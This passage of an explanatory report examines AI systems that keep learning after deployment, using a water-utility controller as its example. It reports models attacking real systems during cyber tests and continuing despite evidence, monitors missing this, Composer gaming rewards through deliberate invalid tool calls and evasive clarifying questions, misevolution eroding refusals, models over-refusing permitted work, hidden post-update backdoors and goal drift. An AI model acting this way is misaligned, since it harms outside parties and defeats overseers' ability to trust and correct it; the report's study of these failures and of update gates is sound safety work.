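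- ε is the sensitivity of the data: the most that their distribution can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss: the least sharply that it curves upwards around its minimum. A sharp curve holds the new model close to its best value.
- β is the smoothness of the loss: the most that its slope can change when the model or the data change by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the condition requires this factor to be below 1.

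Suppose the water utility publishes the controller's demand forecast, θ, and customers use less water when the forecast is high. The loss is ½(y − θ)², where y is actual demand. Its slope with respect to θ is θ − y, which changes by one unit when either number does, so γ and β are both 1. If every extra megalitre in the forecast makes customers use k megalitres less, average demand might be

y = 100 − k(θ − 100)

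The sensitivity ε is then k, and the forecast with the lowest loss is the average demand seen under the previous version. Starting from a forecast of 110, retraining gives:

| Version | Forecast if k = 0.5 | Forecast if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 95 | 88 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 114.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| 5 | 100.6 | 120.7 |

With k = 0.5, the error halves with each update and the forecast approaches 100. With k = 1.2, customers overreact and the error grows by 20% each time. The swings in real demand can't keep growing forever, but they can continue. In another one-variable example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

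Operators would find this fault hard to diagnose, because every sensor is accurate and nobody is attacking the network. They might respond to bad forecasts by retraining more often, which would only make the swings come faster. A better response would be to weaken the feedback, for instance by publishing less alarming forecasts.

Using older data can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining settles in a wider range of problems when it includes data from earlier rounds. In the water example with k = 1.2, using equal amounts of data from the last two versions would give forecasts of 110, 88, 101.2, 106.5, 95.4 and 98.9, and the error would eventually shrink toward zero. However, the controller would adapt more slowly to a real change in demand.

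The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover most modern AI, because it requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of the conditions fails. Retraining may still settle then, but developers have to test to find out.

Retraining can also settle on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for some kinds of loss, the stable model is close to the best one when the feedback is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest loss. Steady forecasts therefore don't show that the water controller is doing well. The utility could learn more by withholding the published forecast from one district for a while and comparing demand there with demand in the others.

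### Mistaken beliefs about what is connected

People can also be wrong about which data a system receives and what its actions can affect. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models, so people were relying on the isolation that the misconfiguration removed.

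Mistaken beliefs about which transcripts involved internet access also hampered the investigation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed other transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic did not find an incident from January 2026 until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

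The models had evidence that could have exposed the mistake, but they handled it badly. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised the truth, but it kept attacking in most reruns.

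Anthropic had earlier described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. An automated monitor could make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated.

Knowing about a connection doesn't make it safe, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. But people who know about a connection can plan for it. They can check for one before every run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. The water utility should run a similar check on its training simulator,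 since a single wrong cable could let a trainee's exercise run real pumps.

### What a disconnected system misses

Cutting a system off from live data protects it from hackers and hoaxes, but it then acts on outdated information. If a water main bursts at 2 p.m. and the controller is still using noon readings, it will keep pumping water into the street. Waymo's main remedy after the San Francisco power cut was to give its cars more live information.

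Live data can also correct the errors it spreads. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) credits AP's correction with restoring the market's lost value within seven minutes. A trading program disconnected after reading the hoax would have missed the correction.

The utility can treat its sources differently. The controller needs pressure readings every couple of seconds, but it could wait ten minutes before acting on online news and require a second, independent source. AP's correction came about four minutes after the false tweet, so a ten-minute wait would have been long enough. But a real warning of contaminated water would also be delayed, so the utility would need a faster route for emergencies, such as a direct phone line from the health authority to the control room.

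## Learning after deployment: how the approved system changes

A pump controller that keeps learning after deployment may adjust its weights to fit false readings from a faulty pressure sensor, and may go on pumping too hard after someone repairs the sensor. The false readings would stop affecting a fixed controller once the sensor was repaired.

Engineers tested and approved one version of the utility's controller before it went into service. If the controller updates its weights every four hours, it goes through six versions a day, or about 2,190 a year, and the approval covers only the first.

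Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe the problem in terms of a system's internal state, z, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. The system draws its response to an input x from a probability distribution that depends on both:

p(response | z, x)

Tests run on Monday still describe a frozen system on Friday, but they may not describe a learning system, because its learned state depends on everything it has received, done and been told about its results. Copies of a learning system also diverge. If ten regions install the same controller and each copy learns from its own network, the regions will soon have ten different controllers but only one test report.

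The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some of these users are security researchers who have good reasons to discuss how attackers break into software. CodeBot gets better at breaking into software, although nobody intended it to, and the original test of its abilities no longer applies.

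A system's safeguards can also go out of date. Developers usually tune monitors on the version they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a monitor may raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, or miss faults that appeared later. Many alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend, also assume a single, unchanging model, according to the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

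### Memory and weights compared

The severity of this problem depends on what changes. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses three scales that separate most changes in memory from most changes in weights.

| Scale | Change in memory | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Readable or opaque | Usually text that people can read | Numbers that are hard to interpret |
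| Bounded or unbounded | Usually bounded, since people can remove the memory and get the tested model back | Can drift arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint |
| Private or shared | One user's notes, or a store that many agents use | One copy's weights, or an update sent to everyone |

Designers can depart from these tendencies. Some memory systems store lists of numbers instead of text, which makes them about as opaque as weights. A utility could also limit how far the weights change by returning to the approved checkpoint every month.

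Readable memory helps only if someone reads it. If the water controller wrote 200 notes a day and an operator spent a minute on each, reading them would take more than three hours. The operator would also have to foresee how each note will affect the controller's behavior. The note "district 7 reads low after rain" looks harmless, but it could lead the controller to ignore a real leak there.

When the copies share what they learn, a bad lesson can harm all ten regions on the same day instead of only one. But keeping their learning separate means running ten sets of tests after every round of updates.

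An agent can also change more completely than either column shows. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported on agents replacing their own model.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding tools show what frequent weight updates involve in practice. The company first used the method on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward, the score that training tries to raise. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

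0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab's model learns to show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

The training method works properly only on reactions to the version it is training, so the company has to release each version to collect data for the next. For Tab, this takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A careful, week-long review would slow the learning, so developers have a technical as well as a commercial reason to keep reviews short.

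In March 2026, Cursor described a similar cycle for Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks:

1. Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. The company runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
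4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

Jackson and colleagues found modest but useful gains when they compared versions of the agent on live users. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a discarded attempt counts as 0. An honest attempt with probability p of success then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is worse than an invalid call whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

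The second trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. This trick was harder to recognise because good programmers ask such questions too, so no single question looked like a fault. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and they changed the reward.

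A test that compares each version only with the one before it can miss this kind of drift. If every new version made 1% fewer edits than the last, and Cursor released one every five hours, edits would fall by about three quarters in a month without any release looking unusual. Comparing each version with the version people originally approved would reveal the change much sooner.

The water controller could learn something similar. If the utility scored it on pressure errors but excluded districts under manual control, training would reward it for handing difficult districts to the operators. Its score would improve, while the operators would get the hardest cases at the worst moments.

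Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training than in simulation but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain when the work isn't done. That is plausible for code, but customers wouldn't complain about a slight overdose of disinfectant, because they can't taste it.

### How agents misevolve

Composer's tricks made it less useful but not dangerous. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning can also weaken an agent's safety when nobody is attacking it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they called this misevolution and looked for it in changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

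Shao and colleagues found that every model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one method they tested, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Safety declined gradually in two small models that they tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. A separate agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

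An AI system's memory can change its behavior even when its weights are fixed. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote itself notes on strategy. With those notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models of 2025 a record of past cases and ratings, then a new request. In more than 60% of the 40 test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the record, no model made these mistakes. But the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a misleading record would build up in normal use.

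In a simulation of 100 customer-service exchanges, the agent behaved consistently until about the 60th, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds please customers. The test used only 10 questions at each stage, but it suggests that memory can change behaviour abruptly. A weekly test might catch a slow decline caused by changes to the weights, yet detect a sudden change like this one days too late.

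An agent can change after deployment by writing or adopting new tools. When agents wrote a small program for one task and reused it in a riskier one, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks files and later use it on a file built to overwrite something outside its folder. An agent that doesn't learn could write equally careless code, so this result reflects bad programming as much as learning, but a saved program repeats its flaw every time the agent uses it. In another test, researchers inserted malicious code into public software and checked whether agents would adopt it. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time.

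An automatic method improved an agent's workflow for writing code over 20 rounds. The final workflow made three attempts and combined them. Although this looked innocuous, the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

Simple instructions recovered part of the loss. For memory, Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. In the workflow's combining step, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety.

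| Result on harmful coding requests | Before learning | After learning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Asking agents to check public software before adopting it worked better, and raised one model's refusals from 7.3% to 69%. All these models are now old, and stronger ones may forget less, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Ordinary, successful work was enough to cause these effects, which is the important finding for an overseer.

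*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, similarly concludes that stored experience can be true and harmless where it arose but become unsafe when an agent applies it more widely or gives it more authority. For example, a note to keep valve 12 shut during this week's repairs is good advice, but it becomes bad advice if the agent treats it as a permanent rule.

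### When old test results protect a bad version

An agent can also learn a shortcut that is safe at first but becomes unsafe when the world changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with programs that check whether a user has permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them run more efficiently.

One shortcut was to reuse the result of a permission check until the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, changed version. This passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, in which one person's access depends on another's. When the person who had delegated access lost it, the other person's token kept its version number, so the program kept using the old result and acted without permission.

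After this change, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs all stayed correct because they checked permission every time.

In a longer experiment with 48 separate editing histories, the software used stored test scores to choose which program to run. In 22 histories it kept running an unsafe program even though the archive contained a correct one, so finding a safe program was not the main difficulty. Repeating the tests under the new rules and updating the scores removed all 22 failures on the original tests. New combinations of events still exposed 3 unsafe programs, so the repeated tests also had gaps.

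Rejecting bad updates did not always help either. One common rule kept the current program running if it and every proposed replacement failed. In all 14 such cases that the researchers compared, this rule left an unsafe program in use, while switching back to the original restored safety. Repairs also worked more often when they started from the original program instead of the failed code. For the same 42 failed programs, editing the failed code left 14 unsafe after six rounds, while editing the original left 1.

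The best-protected systems were fully correct by the end and still cut running costs by more than 43%, excluding the tests. These results are encouraging, but the experiments relied on correct tests and on permission rules that a program can check exactly. A water utility has no equally exact rule for judging whether a pumping plan is wise.

### Why passing tests can't guarantee the next version

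*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests that look only at a model's inputs and outputs cannot reveal what one more update will do, even if they show perfectly how the current model responds.

The proof concerns a network whose final stage multiplies its input x by two matrices of weights in turn:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

Take any invertible matrix A, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The two changes cancel out:

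W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x

The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. But training adjusts each matrix by an amount that depends on the other, so the choice of A affects how the next update changes the network.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1, so it returns the input unchanged. A second network has weights of 20 and 0.05, which also multiply to 1, so it gives the same outputs. Both then receive one update on the same example, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 0.9. Both outputs are 0.1 too high, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each weight decreases by 0.01 times the other weight.

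| | Ordinary network | Its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 20 and 0.05 |
| Output before | x | x |
| Weights after | 0.99 and 0.99 | 19.9995 and −0.15 |
| Output after | 0.98x | about −3x |

The ordinary network moves slightly towards the right answer. The twin now gets even the sign wrong.

Large networks have enough spare weights to make this effect precise. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and for any update data, a model can pass every possible test beforehand and still give a chosen forbidden answer after a single update. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its spare weights.

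Researchers deliberately trained two small language models to give safe answers with their current weights but unsafe answers after a single update on 32 harmless examples. On a standard set of harmful requests, the altered Llama model gave safe answers 95.4% of the time before the update and 8.5% after it. The ordinary Llama model's rate fell only from 97.5% to 97.3% after the same update.

The trap didn't work with every update. Updates on other general instructions usually triggered it, but one on maths problems left the altered Llama model at 92.3%. The trap also failed when the researchers made the update ten times smaller. The researchers don't claim that ordinary training produces such fragile models, and the stability of the unaltered models suggests that it usually doesn't.

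The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. It also weakens the apparently safe plan of allowing any update that changes the weights only slightly, because the distance between two sets of weights can be a poor guide to the difference in behaviour. The utility could still inspect the weights directly, or test each new version after its update and use statistics to judge whether a difference is real.

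### How an agent's goals could change

The failures described so far involve particular habits. Subramani and colleagues consider whether learning could also change an agent's general aims, and describe three ways this could happen.

The most straightforward way an approved system can change is by learning from its daily work. Developers choose training tasks partly to avoid teaching bad habits, but nobody chooses an agent's daily work for that purpose. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent that learns from sales figures might become manipulative. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who object when CodeBot refuses a request. Most have legitimate reasons. If 95 in 100 do, CodeBot learns to stop refusing, because giving in pleases those users and the satisfaction score doesn't include the harm that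 the other 5 cause.

The second route starts when an agent reasons about its own goals. It may come to treat several of them as examples of one simpler goal, as a person might replace everyday moral rules with the single principle of maximising happiness. A water agent told to save electricity, prevent bursts and avoid waste might conclude that all three amount to pumping less, and begin to see customers' demand as the problem. If the agent has lasting memory, it can build on that conclusion the next day instead of losing it when the session ends.

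Goals could also spread between agents that share a memory or receive the same weight updates. Goals that involve influencing later versions may spread more easily than others, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to leave notes that would give later versions the same goal.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Misevolution experiments support the first, since agents in them picked up bad habits from ordinary tasks. The second rests mostly on argument, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way. Known cases of the third have relied on people as go-betweens, as when a chatbot persona persuades users to post text that brings out the same persona in other chats.

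Developers usually do safety training and testing last, after a model has acquired its abilities. If the model keeps learning after release, what it learns can undo that work. It may also learn dangerous information that developers kept out of its training data. To test for these problems before release, developers would have to simulate months of realistic memories, which is expensive and may be impractical.

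Subramani and colleagues see benefits too. Memory in plain text gives people something extra to monitor, and an agent that remembers what it did can explain it better. Staff could also correct a newly discovered fault within hours instead of waiting for the next release. The researchers think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with opaque and unbounded learning, unless competition pushes them to. Cursor's updates are already opaque and shared, although the company tests each version before users receive it.

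### Testing the path instead of the starting point

If a system will change after it is tested, evaluators could test how it tends to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose doing this in two stages.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and let each learn from a different simulated history. Some histories would be ordinary, and others would come from people trying to corrupt the system. At intervals, evaluators would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and usual behavior. The results would show how learning can change the system and how often each change occurs.

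After release, a monitor trained on those histories would use the system's current state and likely next inputs to forecast how its behaviour will change. For the water controller, it might warn that another week of storm data will probably make the controller ignore low readings. The operators would then have days to act instead of seconds, and the utility could stop the learning before anything went wrong.

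Two obstacles could defeat the plan. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the sandbox copy differs from the real controller by a small amount d, the difference doubles with every update, and forecasts become useless once it reaches D. The forecast then lasts for

log₂(D/d) updates

If D is 1,000 times d, that is about 10 updates, or less than two days at six updates a day. Measuring the controller's state ten times more accurately would add only 3.3 updates, or about 13 hours.

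The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. The refund-granting agent might have stayed sensible if one customer had given a different rating. As with the operators' sample of 300 commands, 300 simulated histories that all end well can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%. With 10,000 copies in use, that could mean almost 100 that fail, and an attacker would look for histories that weren't tested in the sandbox.

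Nobody knows whether real systems behave like this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test it on existing learning systems. They also suggest designing systems to be predictable. An update rule could make different copies of a system more alike over time, or a circuit-breaker could pause learning whenever the forecasts become unreliable. Nobody has yet built the full scheme for a general-purpose agent. One partial precedent is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within a conversation.

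### The case for letting systems learn

All of this might suggest freezing the controller on the day it passes its tests. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, reply that a frozen system becomes unsafe too. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and the paper lists four ways in which the world moves away from what a system learned before release:

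- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when published forecasts alter demand for water.
- Conditions change for outside reasons, such as seasons or worn machinery.
- People change their goals or the law changes.
- Events occur that nobody included in the training.

In a small experiment, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a joint that slowly rusts. A fixed controller failed as the friction grew, while one that kept learning continued to work. A water network also rusts, and a controller tuned to new pumps would gradually become less suited to them as they aged.

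One commercial example is Lyft, a ride-hailing company that in 2021 began using a system that learns continually to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. The system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by over $30 million. Before adopting it, Lyft ran extensive trials that alternated between the old and new methods. Its engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

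The argument has limits, acknowledged in the paper. A program that has solved draughts has nothing left to learn, and a system cannot learn without a reliable measure of success. A failing sensor can corrupt that measure, which is a serious limitation for the water network.

More learning does not always improve performance. *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether AI agents improve with experience in six fields including software and demand forecasting, found that agents often read too much into their latest observations. In the experiments on permission checks, only the unmodified original programs stayed safe when the rules changed.

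The main disagreement is about who should decide when a system changes. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that it relies on human judgement about when and how to update. They would let the system decide, and recommend constant monitoring and a fallback in case it misbehaves. They also advise treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This is poor advice for a system that people may need to repair, because operators can't restore an earlier version unless it was saved.

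The need to adapt also doesn't determine how fast a system should learn. If the water utility's pumps lose 2% of their efficiency each year, they lose only about 0.17% between monthly retrainings of the controller. Retraining it every four hours would improve it very little and would create about 180 versions a month instead of one. A heatwave changes demand within hours, but a fixed model can respond to that through its live inputs. Fast weight updates are worth their risk only where the right response to the same inputs changes quickly, as it may for Lyft when a concert ends.

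## Testing each update before it goes live

The water utility can let its controller keep learning and still decide which versions run the pumps. It can do this with an update gate, a test that a changed model must pass before it replaces the running one. The controller issues 43,200 commands a day but changes its weights only six times, so people can control the updates even though they can't review the commands. They choose which skills an update must preserve, how much those skills may decline, and who approves a release. In regulated fields, they may also need a regulator to agree to some changes in advance.

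Cursor already tests each version before release. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, set out a stricter procedure for robots that keep learning:

1. Train several candidate versions and pick one using ordinary development data.
2. Freeze that candidate, and fix the skills to test, the older versions to compare it with, the number of trials and the permitted chance of error.
3. Run the candidate and the older versions on the same fresh cases.
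4. Accept the candidate if the results establish that it meets every requirement, and reject it if they establish that it fails one. Otherwise defer the decision and leave the old version running.
5. Log the evidence and retire the test cases.
6. Keep the old checkpoint, so that staff can restore it if something goes wrong later.

The fresh cases matter because anyone who tries many versions on one small test is partly selecting for luck. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect with a language model that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept any change that scored higher on a fixed set of problems. With 10 problems in each of six categories, the final score overstated the real gain by 4.6 percentage points, and by 6.8 points when the model could see the problems while rewriting. With 40 problems per category, the overstatement was about 1 point, too small to distinguish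 from zero.

### How many trials an update needs

Suppose an update must improve one skill without lowering either of two others by more than 5 points. In each paired trial, the old and new versions face the same situation, such as a simulated burst pipe. The result is +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average result estimates the change in the success rate.

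Ma and Wu allow a 5% chance of ever accepting an update that breaks a requirement. They divide this error budget among all future attempts, giving attempt t the share

α = 6 × 0.05/(π²t²)

These shares add up to 5% however long the system runs. The first attempt gets about 0.0304, or 3%.

One standard test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the fact that each result lies between −1 and 1. With m comparisons and n paired trials in each, its margin of error is

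r = √(2 ln(2m/α)/n)

Now suppose the update leaves an old skill completely unchanged, so every trial gives 0. The test still can't rule out a 5-point loss until r is at most 0.05. With three comparisons, this requires

n ≥ 2 ln(6/0.0304)/0.05², or 4,229 paired trials per comparison

Each pair takes two runs, so the whole test takes 25,374.

The alternative is to count disagreements, meaning trials in which only one version succeeds. If the new version were really 5 points worse, the old one would succeed alone in at least 5% of trials. The chance of never seeing this in n trials is at most 0.95ⁿ. Ma and Wu's test needs four statistical bounds for each of the three comparisons, so each bound gets a twelfth of 0.0304, or 0.00253:

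n ≥ ln(0.00253)/ln(0.95), or 117 paired trials per comparison

The range-based margin is equally wide whether the two versions agree every time or hardly ever. The disagreement test's margin narrows as they agree more often. This test also needs far fewer pairs when the tolerance is strict. For a 2.5-point limit, it needs 237 pairs, while the range-based test needs 16,913.

The figure of 117 is a best case. The disagreement test needs more trials if an update changes the outcome of many of them, for better or worse, and proving an improvement can take longer than proving that nothing changed.

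### What a cautious gate costs

Ma and Wu tried both tests on a simulated robot that pushes objects a set distance. Ten tasks arrived one at a time, two to train the first version and eight to prompt updates. They repeated this 32 times, for a total of 256 updates. With 2,000 test runs (episodes) available at each stage, the range-based test admitted none of the updates and the disagreement test admitted 81, or 31.6%. With 20,000 runs, the range-based test still admitted none, while the disagreement test admitted 229. None of the admitted updates broke a requirement.

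In a second experiment, each decision affected what the robot learned next. An opportunity counted as missed if at least one candidate met every requirement but the robot adopted none that did.

| Rule, with 2,000 test runs per stage | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new task only, adopt everything | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
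| Train with replay, adopt everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Disagreement gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training. A model trained with replay and no gate learned all ten tasks and forgot none. About 6% of its updates broke the rules, but only because they improved performance on the new task too little.

The simulator is very simple. The robot makes a single push, has no camera, always knows which task it faces, and can store every old example. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether replay alone would protect a water network. It does show the weakness of judging a gate only by the bad updates it lets through, since a gate that blocks every update would get a perfect score.

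Whether a gate is worth having depends on the updates it receives. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple condition for the accepted updates to help on average:

παG > (1 − π)βL

π is the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, G is their average gain, and L is the average loss from the others. The gate accepts a share α of the beneficial updates and β of the harmful ones. This α is unrelated to the error budget. Suppose 20% of the water controller's proposed updates raise its reliability by 2 points and the rest lower it by 1 point. Accepting all of them would lose an average of 0.4 points per proposed update. A gate that accepted only 30% of the good updates and 2% of the bad ones would gain about 0.1 points per proposed update.

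Replay produced hardly any bad updates in the pushing experiment, so the gate had little to block. Other learning methods need more protection. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that kept revising a robot agent's software. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. When each revision had to beat the running version, success on simulated tasks rose from 51% to 67%.

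The utility must also decide what kind of error to limit. *SGM* (2025) limits the chance of accepting even one update that brings no improvement. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested two versions of that rule on agents that answered questions or wrote code. One version accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs. The paper's own method limits the expected share of accepted updates that do serious harm. Of the updates it accepted, 2.78% failed to improve the agent, compared with 45.59% under the common rule of accepting any update that raises the score.

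Yet the final results were close, with average gains of 24.8 points under the new method and 23.6 under the common rule. The methods differed more in how far performance fell below an earlier level along the way, which averaged 5 points under the common rule and 0.05 points under the new method. A temporary fall may be harmless in an experiment, but a bad pump controller can burst a pipe before the next update corrects it. The settings Gao and colleagues used would also be too lenient for a safety skill, because they counted a loss as serious only if it reached 10 points and allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to cause such a loss.

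### Drift through small steps

Comparing each version with the one people originally approved can reveal a steady decline, such as Composer making fewer and fewer edits, but it can miss the loss of a skill the system gained later. In Ma and Wu's example, a success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26, which is still within 5 points of the original. A gate that compares each version only with its predecessor and tolerates a 5-point loss could allow that fall in 13 updates, or just over two days at six updates a day.

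The remedy is to keep a reference version for each skill that can move up but not down. After the gate accepts an update, the new version becomes the reference for an old skill only if the test shows it is at least as good as the current reference. Once the reference reaches 0.90, later versions must stay above 0.85. Small gains may be impossible to confirm individually, but they can add up until the test detects them.

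Hamm and Zhang prove that if each version is compared only with its predecessor, k accepted updates can lower a skill by k times the tolerance. They also prove that with a fixed or rising reference, the loss can't exceed the tolerance plus twice the largest measurement error, however many updates follow. In their simulations of skills that conflict strongly, some skill fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs that used the previous version as the reference, and in under 1% of runs with a fixed or rising reference. The fixed reference still allowed falls of more than 20 points from a skill's best level in up to 66% of runs, compared with at most 2% for the rising one.

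An average score can hide such losses. In Hamm and Zhang's experiment with a language model, 13 of 30 runs without a separate check on each skill lost more than 20 points on some skill at some stage. In one, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the score on simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so a test given only then would not have detected these losses.

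A drawback of the rising reference is that it rejects any update that loses too much of an earlier gain. It can also become unfair. If the controller set its record during a mild spring, every later version may fall short of it in a heatwave. Ma and Wu's guarantee assumes that test conditions stay the same, and they require a new standard to be set and logged when conditions change. Someone at the utility therefore has to decide when a lower standard is reasonable.

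### Longer tests or more frequent updates

Suppose the utility's simulator needs 30 seconds for each paired trial. These are the shortest possible tests for skills that an update leaves unchanged:

| Test | Paired trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, 3 comparisons, first attempt | 351 | 2.9 hours |
| Disagreements, 10 comparisons, eighth attempt | 2,220 | 18.5 hours |
| Range-based, 3 comparisons, first attempt | 12,687 | 4.4 days |

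Only the first fits into the controller's four-hour cycle. More computers would shorten the others, but not trials on real pipes. Frequent updates also use up the error budget. After a year of six attempts a day, the disagreement test would need 417 pairs per comparison instead of 117. After a year of monthly attempts, it would need 214.

Short tests are useful for a quick search among versions of a model, but they can miss frequent failures. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a 19-item test for choosing among many checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model that edits programmers' code. Scores were 14 or higher and fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. Even a model that passes all 19 items could have a failure rate of nearly 15%, at 95% confidence.

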